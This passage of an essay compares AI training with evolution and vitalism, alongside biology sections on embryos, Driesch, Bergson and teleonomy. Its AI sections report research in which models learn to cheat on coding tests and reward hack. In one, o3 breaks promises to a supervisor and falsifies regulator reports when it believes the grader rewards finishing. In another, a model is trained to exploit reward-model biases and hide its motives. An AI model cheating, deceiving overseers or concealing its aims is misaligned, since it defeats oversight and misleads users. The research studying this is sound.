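Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found something similar for cheating in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a Qwen model entirely on programs that only appeared to solve their problems. When the training prompts included an instruction to cheat, the trained model cheated less and wrote more correct programs. In an experiment on flattery, though, just changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

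Any unusual instruction could help by making training look different from testing. To check for this, Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely matched a working instruction but didn't mention errors in the code, and it had no protective effect. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as one about avoiding a programming language, and these worked much worse than requests to cheat. The instruction's meaning therefore matters. However, Riché and Warncke compared seven experimental setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and found that a fixed instruction can tie what a model learns to that instruction, regardless of its meaning. Some of the apparent protection probably comes from this effect.

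These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, so they do not show whether a reward would have the same effect. Jose and Stastny tested that by giving all the models the same problems and reward but telling some of them that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models also learned to cheat, but they scored about as low for misalignment as models that had never cheated. The UK AISI team had found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so the result may depend on the model or the tasks.

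Where this result holds, it is strong evidence against the idea that a reward puts its own content into a network. The model earned the same reward for the same kind of act with and without the instruction, but it was breaking a rule in one case and following an instruction in the other. Reinforcement seems to have strengthened whichever tendency produced the act.

But the disposition may still be present after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and gave them harmless instructions instead, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Misaligned answers returned, although the harmless instructions had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

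They found a similar problem with Betley's control dataset about teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it looked fine on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a remark about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code gave almost none with or without the remark. The result is well controlled, with seven models in each group, but GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

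In the most extreme case, the examples included 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the trained models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of test answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most models. When that instruction was restored, the models identified themselves as Hitler almost every time. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters, because the instruction had become a cue for the behaviour regardless of its meaning.

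### Models that follow the grader

Some models come to seek reward, although so far reward has seemed to strengthen other dispositions without becoming an aim itself, as some theorists of reinforcement learning argue it should. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to help the user behaves the same as one that aims for a high score, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness.

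Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader by changing what the model believes the grader prefers. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one harmless style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did coding tasks that did not mention these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should write in different styles, each matching what it believes the grader prefers.

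The documents had to set the two preferences against each other, because when the researchers described only one party's preference in early trials, models inferred that the others agreed. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

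The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to follow the grader grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The researchers included EU law as an authority that should hardly matter to a programmer. Preferences changed much less when the documents set two of users, leadership and the law against each other, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents about anybody's wishes. The increase in following the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

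They also tested honesty in a task where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needed to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
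|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader would reward. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could complete its task by falsifying reports to a regulator. The documents may have made all the models more honest by discussing honesty so much, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the percentages.

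Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader's preferences more than they had before the training. Changing which style the grader preferred shifted how often GPT-OSS-120B used a given style by 33 percentage points before this training and 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Neither comparison separates the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, which would require copies trained for just as long with tests they could not cheat.

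The method depends on implanted beliefs, and Jose and Stastny's results give a reason to be careful with them. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then endorsed it, even when challenged, but when they learned to cheat they became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. A model's stated beliefs are evidently a poor guide to how it will generalise. However, Højmark and colleagues measured their models' behaviour, not their stated beliefs, and if the training had failed to implant the beliefs, that would normally have made the measured difference smaller.

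The o3 result is good evidence that reward-seeking increased in that run. But it was a single run, with no second o3 trained on a different reward to serve as a control, as the untrained rats did in Melbourne. Most of the tasks were short and involved code, so it is unclear whether the model has a drive that extends to other work. The test also can't be used to determine whether the model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

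This evidence fits the inoculation results better than it first appears to. A model that works out what the grader will check and then does it earns high scores on many kinds of task. Its successful attempts will often include this reasoning, so training will strengthen the reasoning. The CoinRun agents had no way to reason about how the game awarded points, while o3 had read about graders and could discuss them. A model can therefore come to aim for a reward if thinking about the reward helped the model earn it.

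### Whether training creates abilities or brings them out

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a network tries, which raises Eimer's old objection that selection cannot create anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues similarly argued that the methods of the time did "not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns", and that a model's reasoning abilities after reinforcement learning remained bounded by those of the base model it started from.

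The usual way to test such a claim is to give both models many attempts at each problem. A base model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model has become more reliable at solving a problem it could already solve.

But whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Suppose a solution needs six independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will get all six right about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost never reveal the ability. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, more than half of all attempts succeed. Training has then made a very rare combination common, as selection did with the genes that darkened Castle's rats.

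Each gene darkened Castle's rats slightly, so selection could favour the genes one at a time. But a scorer that rewards only complete solutions gives no credit for a single correct step, so a network that almost never completes one has almost nothing to learn from. Easier problems that need only some of the steps would let training reward those steps separately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can carry a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that the limit they found might come from poor exploration, or from training that lacked repeated interaction with an environment. Their finding is best read as a limit of particular methods, and Eimer's objection fails here, as in biology, because repeated selection can build on its own results.

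Eimer also argued that variation runs in a few directions and that these shape the outcome. This argument holds up better for networks. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that a model could learn to cheat when as little as 1% of its fine-tuning examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task.

Emergent misalignment also seems to depend on what a model has already learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. That is only a correlation, but Jose and Stastny showed by experiment that earlier associations can affect what reinforcement learning instills. They trained a model on invented documents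 saying that reward hackers judge right and wrong by consequences, then rewarded it for cheating. The model began to give noticeably more answers based on consequences to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect alone.

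## Embryos, vitalism and the scientific meaning of purpose

Breeding and training experiments compare what goes into a process with what comes out. By the late 1880s, embryologists were also intervening partway through development, taking embryos apart and watching what the pieces did. Their results gave vitalism its best evidence.

### Driesch's sea urchins

Besides his theory of heredity, Weismann also had a theory of development. He supposed that the nucleus of a fertilised egg contains an elaborate invisible structure, with a part for every part of the adult, and that cell division splits this structure up among the cells. The first division might separate the parts for the right side of the body from those for the left, and the next might separate upper from lower, until each cell held only the piece that determined its own fate. The German anatomist Wilhelm Roux held a similar view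 and published a test of it in 1888. After a frog's egg had divided once, he killed one of the two cells with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo.

Hans Driesch attended Weismann's lectures for two semesters. According to *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy*, he spent the decade after his doctorate travelling between marine research stations. In 1891 he tried Roux's experiment on sea urchins, whose eggs survive rough handling. He shook the embryos hard at the two-cell stage, which either killed one cell or separated the two.

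In *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*, Driesch recalls that he fully expected half-embryos. At first he seemed to have them. When a normal embryo would have had 16 cells, his had eight, which formed half a sphere and were exactly the sizes expected in half an embryo. But that evening the edges began to bend together, and by morning a small, complete hollow ball was swimming in the dish. He still expected half a gut to form the next day, but he found a whole embryo, which became a small but otherwise normal larva.

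A single cell from the four-cell stage could also produce a whole larva. Driesch then squeezed embryos between glass plates so that the eight cells, which normally form two rings of four, lay in one flat sheet. This gave the nuclei different neighbours, which on Weismann's theory should have produced a disordered body, but the embryos became normal larvae. He also fused two embryos and raised one giant animal from them. Cell division therefore could not be dividing a plan of the body among the cells.

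By contrast, isolated cells from the embryos of comb jellies, which resemble jellyfish, grew into half-larvae. Driesch and Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later became a geneticist, cut material from one side of a comb jelly's egg without touching the nucleus, and the larva had the same defects as one grown from half an embryo. Morgan also found out why Roux had obtained half a frog embryo. The surviving cell formed half an embryo if left undisturbed, but could form a whole one if Morgan turned it over so that its contents could rearrange themselves.

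### Why Driesch thought no machine could do it

Driesch defined a machine broadly, as any specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a specific result. He granted that such a machine might explain normal development. But almost any piece of the embryo above a certain size could grow into a whole larva, so every such piece would have to contain a complete machine. Two overlapping pieces can share most of their material, and the shared material would have to form, say, the front of one machine and the middle of the other. Since the pieces can vary in size as well, every bit of the embryo would have to serve as every part of some machine. Driesch thought this absurd, because a machine "cannot remain itself if you remove parts of it".

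Driesch had already ruled out external stimuli and a chemical compound that directs development as it breaks down. He concluded that something else guides the material towards the complete form and called it *entelechy*, adapting Aristotle's word for what has its end within itself. He said openly that this was a proof by exclusion.

Driesch was also more careful than his reputation suggests. *Tubularia*, a small marine animal on a stalk, regrows a lost head by first forming two rings of tentacle buds. When Driesch removed one ring, some animals kept the other and grew the rest of the head later, some dissolved it and started again, and some divided it into two. He declined to argue for vitalism "in this easy way", although the animals looked very much as if they were pursuing one end by different means. He assumed that differences in age or metabolism determined which route each animal took.

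A proof by exclusion works only if it rules out every alternative. Driesch left out the possibility that every cell contains a full copy of the instructions and that signals from its surroundings determine which ones it uses. He had dismissed a similar idea, a machine that is the same in all its parts, as absurd, but cells routinely produce this arrangement by copying their DNA.

He also overstated how freely an experimenter can cut up an embryo. He recorded in his own notes that when the cut ran near the embryo's equator, the upper half usually developed no further than a hollow ball. The first two divisions of a sea urchin's egg run from pole to pole, like cuts that quarter an orange, so each of the first four cells has material from every level. The third division separates top from bottom, and the top cells on their own lack what they need to make a gut.

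### Bergson's life force as an answer and as a question

Henri Bergson looked for the limits of mechanism in evolution rather than in embryos. His favourite evidence was that scallops and vertebrates both have complex eyes, although their common ancestor had no such eye. If evolution only accumulates accidents, he asked, why should two long series of accidents produce the same complicated organ? Two people wandering at random might meet, he argued, but they would not trace identical paths. In *Creative Evolution* (1911), he concluded that hereditary change which keeps accumulating in one direction must come from "some sort of effort", much deeper than any individual's, which he called the *élan vital*.

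Bergson's comparison with wanderers leaves out selection. A change that sharpens an image is useful to both a scallop and a fish, so selection can push both lineages in the same direction without any shared effort. The eyes are also less alike than Bergson supposed. In 1965 Michael Land showed that the scallop's eye forms its image with a curved mirror behind the retina, while a vertebrate's eye uses a lens.

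Bergson rejected the idea that evolution carries out a plan, because a plan fixed in advance would leave as little room for novelty as strict mechanism does. He also doubted that each organism has its own vital principle, since an organism's cells are partly independent and it begins as part of its parents' bodies. He therefore differed from Driesch more than critics have often acknowledged.

Tahar (2022), in *Bergson's Vitalisms*, also defends Bergson, arguing that the élan vital in *Creative Evolution* is a "heuristic image", which points to something science could not yet explain and invites people to investigate it. Bergson himself said it was only an image. He called the vital principle "a sort of label affixed to our ignorance", and thought it at least reminded people of their ignorance, while mechanism encouraged them to forget it. *Bergson's Encounter with Biology* adds that he claimed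 to have reached the idea only by following biological evidence.

This defence is partly right. A label for ignorance does no harm as long as everybody treats it as a label. But Bergson's remark was about the principle other vitalists proposed, and the élan was his own suggestion for what produces directed change. When he writes that such change "must certainly" come from an effort, he is answering the question of what produces it. Tahar herself thinks the élan may have become a spiritual force in his later work on religion.

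### How vitalism lost

Julian Huxley admired Bergson and wrote in a notebook around 1916, "Great is Darwin, and Bergson his poet". In *Essays of a Biologist* (1923) he still called Bergson's vision of evolution unsurpassed, but judged him "a good poet but a bad scientist". Huxley wrote that explaining biological progress by an élan vital is like explaining a train's movement by an *élan locomotif* of the engine. The phrase names the movement but doesn't help anyone work out what would make the train go faster or stop.

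Huxley proposed a "biological pressure" instead. Variations that open up a new way of living, as lungs did for vertebrates, have an unusually high survival value. The most advanced forms therefore become more advanced over time, while simple ones persist beside them. He admitted that "pressure" was also just an analogy, but it stood for variation and survival, which biologists can count.

Entelechy was open to the same objection as the élan. Driesch inferred it from embryos that made themselves whole, and when comb jelly embryos failed to do so, he blamed the material of the egg. Entelechy could not be used to predict which eggs would succeed, so no result could count against it.

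Huxley's joke showed that the word explained nothing, but it did not explain *regulation*, an embryo's ability to restore its normal form after a disturbance. Embryologists took most of the century to do that.

In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold took a small piece of tissue from the spot where a newt embryo's cells begin to fold inwards, and grafted it onto the belly side of a differently coloured newt embryo. A second embryo grew there, joined to the first, and much of it consisted of host cells that would otherwise have become belly. Biologists call the graft's redirection of neighbouring cells *induction*. In 1932 Spemann's circle reported that such tissue could still induce nervous tissue after heat or alcohol had killed it, so the influence was evidently chemical.

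Driesch had considered another kind of chemical explanation, in which a substance spreads inwards from the end of a fragment, so that its concentration differs from place to place. He objected that differences in concentration alone could hardly produce different kinds of structure. He also argued that the fragment would form parts of normal size at its ends with nothing in the middle, instead of a small whole.

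Lewis Wolpert answered the objection about intensity in 1969. Suppose the concentration of some substance falls evenly from 90 to 0 along a row of 90 cells. If cells turn blue above 60, white between 30 and 60, and red below 30, the row becomes a French flag with 30 cells in each stripe, so differences in amount have produced differences in kind. If the row is then cut to 45 cells and the concentrations at its ends return to 90 and 0, the slope doubles and each stripe has 15 cells. The proportions stay the same although no cell has any information about the whole. In 1988 Wolfgang Driever and Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard found a protein that forms such a gradient in fly embryos, and changing its amount moved the boundary of the head.

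The objection about size was harder to answer. If the substance simply fades with distance from its source, the boundaries always fall 30 and 60 cells away. A row of 45 cells will have 30 blue cells, 15 white ones and no red stripe. To keep its proportions, the embryo must adjust the gradient to its own size, which requires feedback.

Bruno Reversade and Edward De Robertis described such feedback in frogs in 2005. A group of signalling proteins called BMPs acts most strongly on the embryo's belly side. Cells on the back make a related protein, ADMP, and make more of it when BMP signalling falls. When an experimenter cuts away the belly half, signalling falls, ADMP rises, and the remaining half rebuilds the missing end of the BMP gradient. Without ADMP, the half embryo cannot do this properly.

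So Driesch had found a real phenomenon but explained it badly. Weismann instead protected his theory by supposing that certain cells keep a reserve supply of instructions for repairs. He treated repair as a special arrangement, though it turned out to be a general ability of many embryos. Drack (2015) reports in *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution* that Bertalanffy, a Viennese biologist who rejected vitalism, credited Driesch with bringing the idea of wholeness into science. Bertalanffy thought the vitalists had asked the important questions and answered them badly. He allowed biologists to talk of purpose when they describe what an organ is good for, but required causes when they explain how it works.

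### Purpose without a purposive cause

Many biologists avoided even describing behaviour as purposeful. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh complained that colleagues would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. He proposed the word *teleonomy* for organisation that serves an end, without implying that the end causes the earlier events that lead to it.

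Ernst Mayr distinguished two kinds of cause that people can be asking about when they ask "why". His example was a warbler that left his summer home in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The *proximate* causes were the shortening days, the bird's physiological response to them and the weather that night. The *ultimate* cause was a history of selection in which insect-eating birds that stayed for the winter starved. Neither explanation requires the warbler to know anything about winter.

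Mayr later gave teleonomy a narrower meaning than Pittendrigh had. In 1974 he wrote that a process is teleonomic if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program", and for organisms he meant a genetic program. He believed this solved the problem of purpose. But if "program" means only whatever makes development turn out right, it explains no more than entelechy did. The term does explain something when biologists can identify a gene, change it and predict what will go wrong.

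In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces both versions of teleonomy to an influential 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. The paper explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a system measures its distance from a target and acts to reduce it. Nahas objects that a goal has to belong to an agent. A machine's purpose comes from the people who make or use it, so in his view a theory modelled on machines cannot explain how an organism has purposes of its own.

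Nahas is right that feedback alone does not settle whose goal it is. But he describes agents as systems that pursue a way of life through many goal-directed activities. That description helps little when people disagree about whether the activities are goal-directed at all.

### What makes pumping the function of a heart

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference by saying that a thing's function is an effect that is the reason the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. The sound is a by-product, even though doctors find it useful.

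Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample in which a laboratory hose leaks gas that knocks out anybody who comes to repair it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but knocking people out is hardly its function. Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids the problem by requiring a history of copying, which the leak lacks, so it has no function. On her view, a heart's function is what earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive and leave descendants with hearts.

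Philosophers call this the *selected-effects* theory. Under it, a trait can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and sperm have the function of fertilising eggs even though the great majority never do.

One objection is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in 1628, more than two centuries before the theory of natural selection. Defenders reply that people also recognised water before they knew its chemical composition. Robert Cummins proposed a rival theory in 1975, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of the larger system, regardless of history. Physiologists often use "function" this way. But Cummins's theory does not explain why the part exists, which is the question that arises about the products of selection or training.

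### Treating evolution or organisms as agents

Biologists also write as if organisms were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, or as if natural selection were choosing designs. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha argued that these two habits need separate justification.

Treating an organism as an agent can be useful if its traits work together towards one end. A biologist can then ask how many eggs a bird "should" lay to raise the most chicks, and check the answer against real nests. The method fails if parts of the organism work against each other, because its traits then serve no single end. Some male mice, for example, carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it and so gets into 90% or more of their young. Males with two copies are sterile, if they survive at all.

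Okasha found it much harder to justify treating selection itself as an agent. Trees in a forest would all save wood if they stayed short, but any tree slightly taller than its neighbours gets more light. Selection therefore makes all of them tall, which an agent who wanted the best forest would not have chosen.

Someone who says that a bird "wants" to maximise its offspring is therefore using a method for predicting what selection has produced. The prediction may succeed even though the bird has no idea of offspring. Bergson made a similar point in *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* about animals that play dead. An animal may do something "well-contrived and appropriate" without foreseeing the result, and one that lies still to avoid attack need not have any idea of death.

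### A heart, a thermostat and a foraging rat

Three cases show that these are separate questions: whether a process aims at anything, whether its product has a function, and whether that product has a goal.

| | Did the process that made it aim at anything? | Does it have a function? | Does it have a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | No | Yes, pumping blood | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, its designers did | Yes, keeping a room at a set temperature | Only in a very thin sense |
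| Foraging rat | No | Yes, its foraging supplies nourishment | Yes, at least sometimes |

The thermostat is a borderline case. Its setting represents a temperature, and it switches the heating on and off to reach that temperature. But a goal, as defined earlier, must also steer behaviour in varied circumstances, and the thermostat meets this condition poorly. It runs the heating for longer if somebody opens a window, but it has no other way to warm the room if somebody disconnects the boiler.

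In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. When these rats could press the lever again, they pressed it less than the other rats did, although neither group got pellets for pressing. Illness had never followed pressing, so the pressing itself had not become unpleasant. These rats must have represented the pellets as the result of pressing and no longer wanted them.

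Adams found a limit to this in 1982. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Longer training with the same reward had apparently turned goal-directed pressing into a habit.

The example of the hunting wolves suggested that a process without aims can produce something that has aims, and the experiment in which rats pressed less supports this.

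But a thing can have a function without wanting to perform it. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen showed this in 1938 with greylag geese, which use their bills to roll stray eggs back to the nest. If the experimenter removes the egg after the goose has started, the goose often keeps drawing its bill back anyway. The movement functions to retrieve eggs, but getting an egg into the nest is not what guides it to completion.

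The CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin after it was moved, are a similar case. On Wright's account, their habit of running right had the function of reaching coins, because training strengthened the habit for leading to them. A language model's dispositions may likewise exist because they earned reward, although the model has no interest in reward.

### Names offered as causes, and mechanisms offered as denials

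The vitalists named something unexplained and then treated the name as its cause. A claim about a drive in an AI system makes the same mistake if the only evidence for the drive is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose a model refuses to give up on a task, and somebody attributes this to a "drive to complete tasks". That attribution only redescribes what the model did. It becomes an explanation if it predicts what the model will do in quite different work and identifies a change in training or in the network that would weaken the behaviour. The drive is only a label if its proponents can use it to account for every outcome, as Driesch could with his eggs.

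The opposite error is to deny that something has a goal because an investigation has found only mechanism. People make this error when they argue that a language model cannot want anything because it merely multiplies and adds numbers. A rat's brain consists of cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals, so by the same argument the rat never wanted the pellets. Driesch made a related assumption, that a machine could not regulate. Biologists explained regulation when they found the feedback in frog embryos, and nobody concluded that embryos do not regulate.

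The claim that a model has no goals also needs to make predictions. If the model is acting only from habit, it should keep behaving the same way after the outcome loses its value, as the overtrained rats did, and no internal representation of the outcome should control its behavior.

*Tubularia* shows the risk of inferring too much from behaviour. Finding another route when the usual one is blocked is good evidence that something regulates the outcome, but this brainless animal can do it while regrowing its head. There is more evidence about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they wrote about the scorer they were trying to satisfy. But what a model writes may not be what controls its behaviour. To check this, researchers must find the controlling state inside the network and change it.

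## What the inside of a network shows about goals

A model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong without any deception. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the calculation inside the network and found a different method. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and learned to do it separately.

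To test the claim that a model wants something, researchers have to find the internal state that represents the outcome and alter it. Such experiments might reveal planning, in which a network represents steps it has not yet taken and uses them to choose the next one. They might reveal an objective, which is an outcome that the network represents and selects its steps to bring about. Or they might reveal a drive, which is an objective that guides the network across many unrelated tasks. A system can have some of these without the others. A satnav, for example, plans a route to whatever address the driver enters but has no drive towards any particular place.

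### Reading a network's activity and changing it

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula for predicting something from them. Suppose part of a network has the activations 0.2 and 1.5, and a probe for "turns left next" multiplies them by −1 and 2 and adds the results. The score is 2.8, and if the probes for other directions give lower scores, the prediction is a left turn. Researchers find the multipliers by training the probe on many examples where they know what the network did next.

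A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the activations and letting the network continue its computation. Adding the probe's multipliers to the activations above gives −0.8 and 3.5, which raises the score from 2.8 to 7.8. If the network uses this information to choose its moves, it should now turn left more often.

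Both methods need controls. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to human emotions, because the standard analysis at the time did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that research on neural networks has the same problem. Probes, and even some interventions, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A researcher who expects to find a goal could therefore think they had found one in an untrained network.

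### Planning in a puzzle game

In the game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for looking ahead.

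The researchers guessed that a network that plans would represent whether the player would later step onto each square and whether a box would later leave it, along with the direction of each move. They trained probes for both on 3,000 games. These probes did far better than comparison probes given only the board, so the network itself had computed much of this information.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels the network started with a short route that could not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made it stand still for five moves before starting, the predicted paths became more accurate, as we would expect if the network was still working on a plan.

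Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one of the boxes. The network normally took the short route. They altered its activations to represent that nothing would use the short route and that the first step would be along the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

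For the player's route, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size worked in about 30%. For the box's route, it worked in 56% of cases in the first layer, compared with 32% for random changes, and in 81% of cases in the third layer, compared with 4% for random changes. The third-layer result is therefore much stronger evidence.

This is good evidence of planning, since changing the represented steps changed the actual ones in the predicted way. Ruling out planning in a model-free network because nobody built it in would have been the same kind of mistake Driesch made when he decided in advance what a machine could not do.

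The experiment is less informative about the objective. The researchers changed only the network's route, and it still reached the same end, with all the boxes on targets. To show that the network represents the end itself, they would have to alter that representation and see the boxes go somewhere else. The experiment can hardly test for a drive, because a network that plays only Sokoban has no other task in which one could appear. Bush and colleagues found similar planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether it arises in networks and environments generally.

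### Planning ahead in a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, as its writing one word at a time would suggest.

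When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It often changed the whole line to fit the injected word. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, steering the model towards "green" at any position other than the line break had no effect.

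Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are chosen from the successes, so they show that the model can plan but not how often it does.

Other models seem to plan less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, but interventions showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. *What's the plan?* reports that steering could change the rhymes of many models. The two results may be compatible, because a model might respond to a strong artificial signal even if it doesn't use the weaker one that arises naturally.

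*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, under which the same representation must influence both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models meet it in simple cases. They represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it instead of "a", and removing that representation changes what they write. In couplets, large models often settled on a rhyme in advance, but even they seldom planned far ahead in this sense.

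A planned rhyme is an outcome that the model represents and writes towards, so in a small way it fits the definition of a goal. But it lasts for only one line and comes from the request for a couplet. People who worry about AI systems' goals usually mean goals that the user did not ask for and that persist across conversations.

### An objective that researchers hid on purpose

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have such an objective. The objective concerned *reward models*, networks that engineers train to predict human ratings and then use to score another model's attempts. Reward models can have biases, and exploiting those biases is a form of reward hacking.

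The researchers first trained their model on documents about a fictional study that listed such biases, including a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on some of the biases and left the others out. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it concealed its motives when asked.

The model also began to act on biases left out of its training, for instance by adding a rhyme about the poem it had just written. It became more likely to act on new biases described to it in conversation, too. A collection of separate habits would not explain this, because the model had never practised these behaviours.

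Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams could examine the weights and search the training data, which included the documents about the fictional study. An objective that arose by accident would probably not be described in the data, so it would be harder to find.

Lindsey and colleagues later looked inside this model and found a feature that represented the biases from the fictional study. It was active for all 100 short questions they presented as a conversation with an assistant. Without that format, it was active for only one of the questions, a request for a poem. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones.

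| Behaviour | Did the researchers train it directly? | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about its own poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911, after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote, after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |

On its own, this might only show that the model had lost access to a piece of knowledge, which could change its behaviour without revealing its goal. The new biases help to answer this objection, because describing one gave the model different information about what reward models rate highly, and its behaviour changed to match. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it reasonable to say that the model represented getting high scores from reward models as an objective. Since this objective affected answers about poems, law and cooking, it also comes close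 to a drive.

One of the trained behaviours worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the influence on this answer came from pathways that connected recipes to chocolate without involving the bias features. Direct training had apparently produced a habit alongside the objective, as long training did in Adams's rats. The objective still had some influence, since suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An observer who saw only the model's answer could not have told how much of it was due to habit.

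### Wrong answers that look deliberate

Researchers can also find less purpose inside a network than its behaviour suggested. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. From this behaviour alone, the model would seem to know the answers and to be deliberately misleading a dangerous user.

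The researchers traced the errors to *attention*, the part of the network that retrieves information from earlier in the text. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature associated with refusal, which reduced attention to the correct answer. Counteracting that single feature brought accuracy back up to 93%.

The score is also evidence against deliberate deception. A model that knew the answers and always tried to mislead would get nearly every question wrong, while guessing between two options would give about 50%. The score is not decisive, because a model that misled users on half of the questions would also score about 50%. The simplest reading of this informal report is that the model often failed to retrieve the right answer when it detected harm.

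Still, this mechanism may have a function. Training may well have strengthened it because refusing harmful requests earned reward, just as selection gave the greylag goose its egg-rolling movement. The evidence for a goal in the hidden-objective study also consists of mechanisms, but the features in that study represented an outcome and influenced several behaviours that served it.

### Turning activity into text

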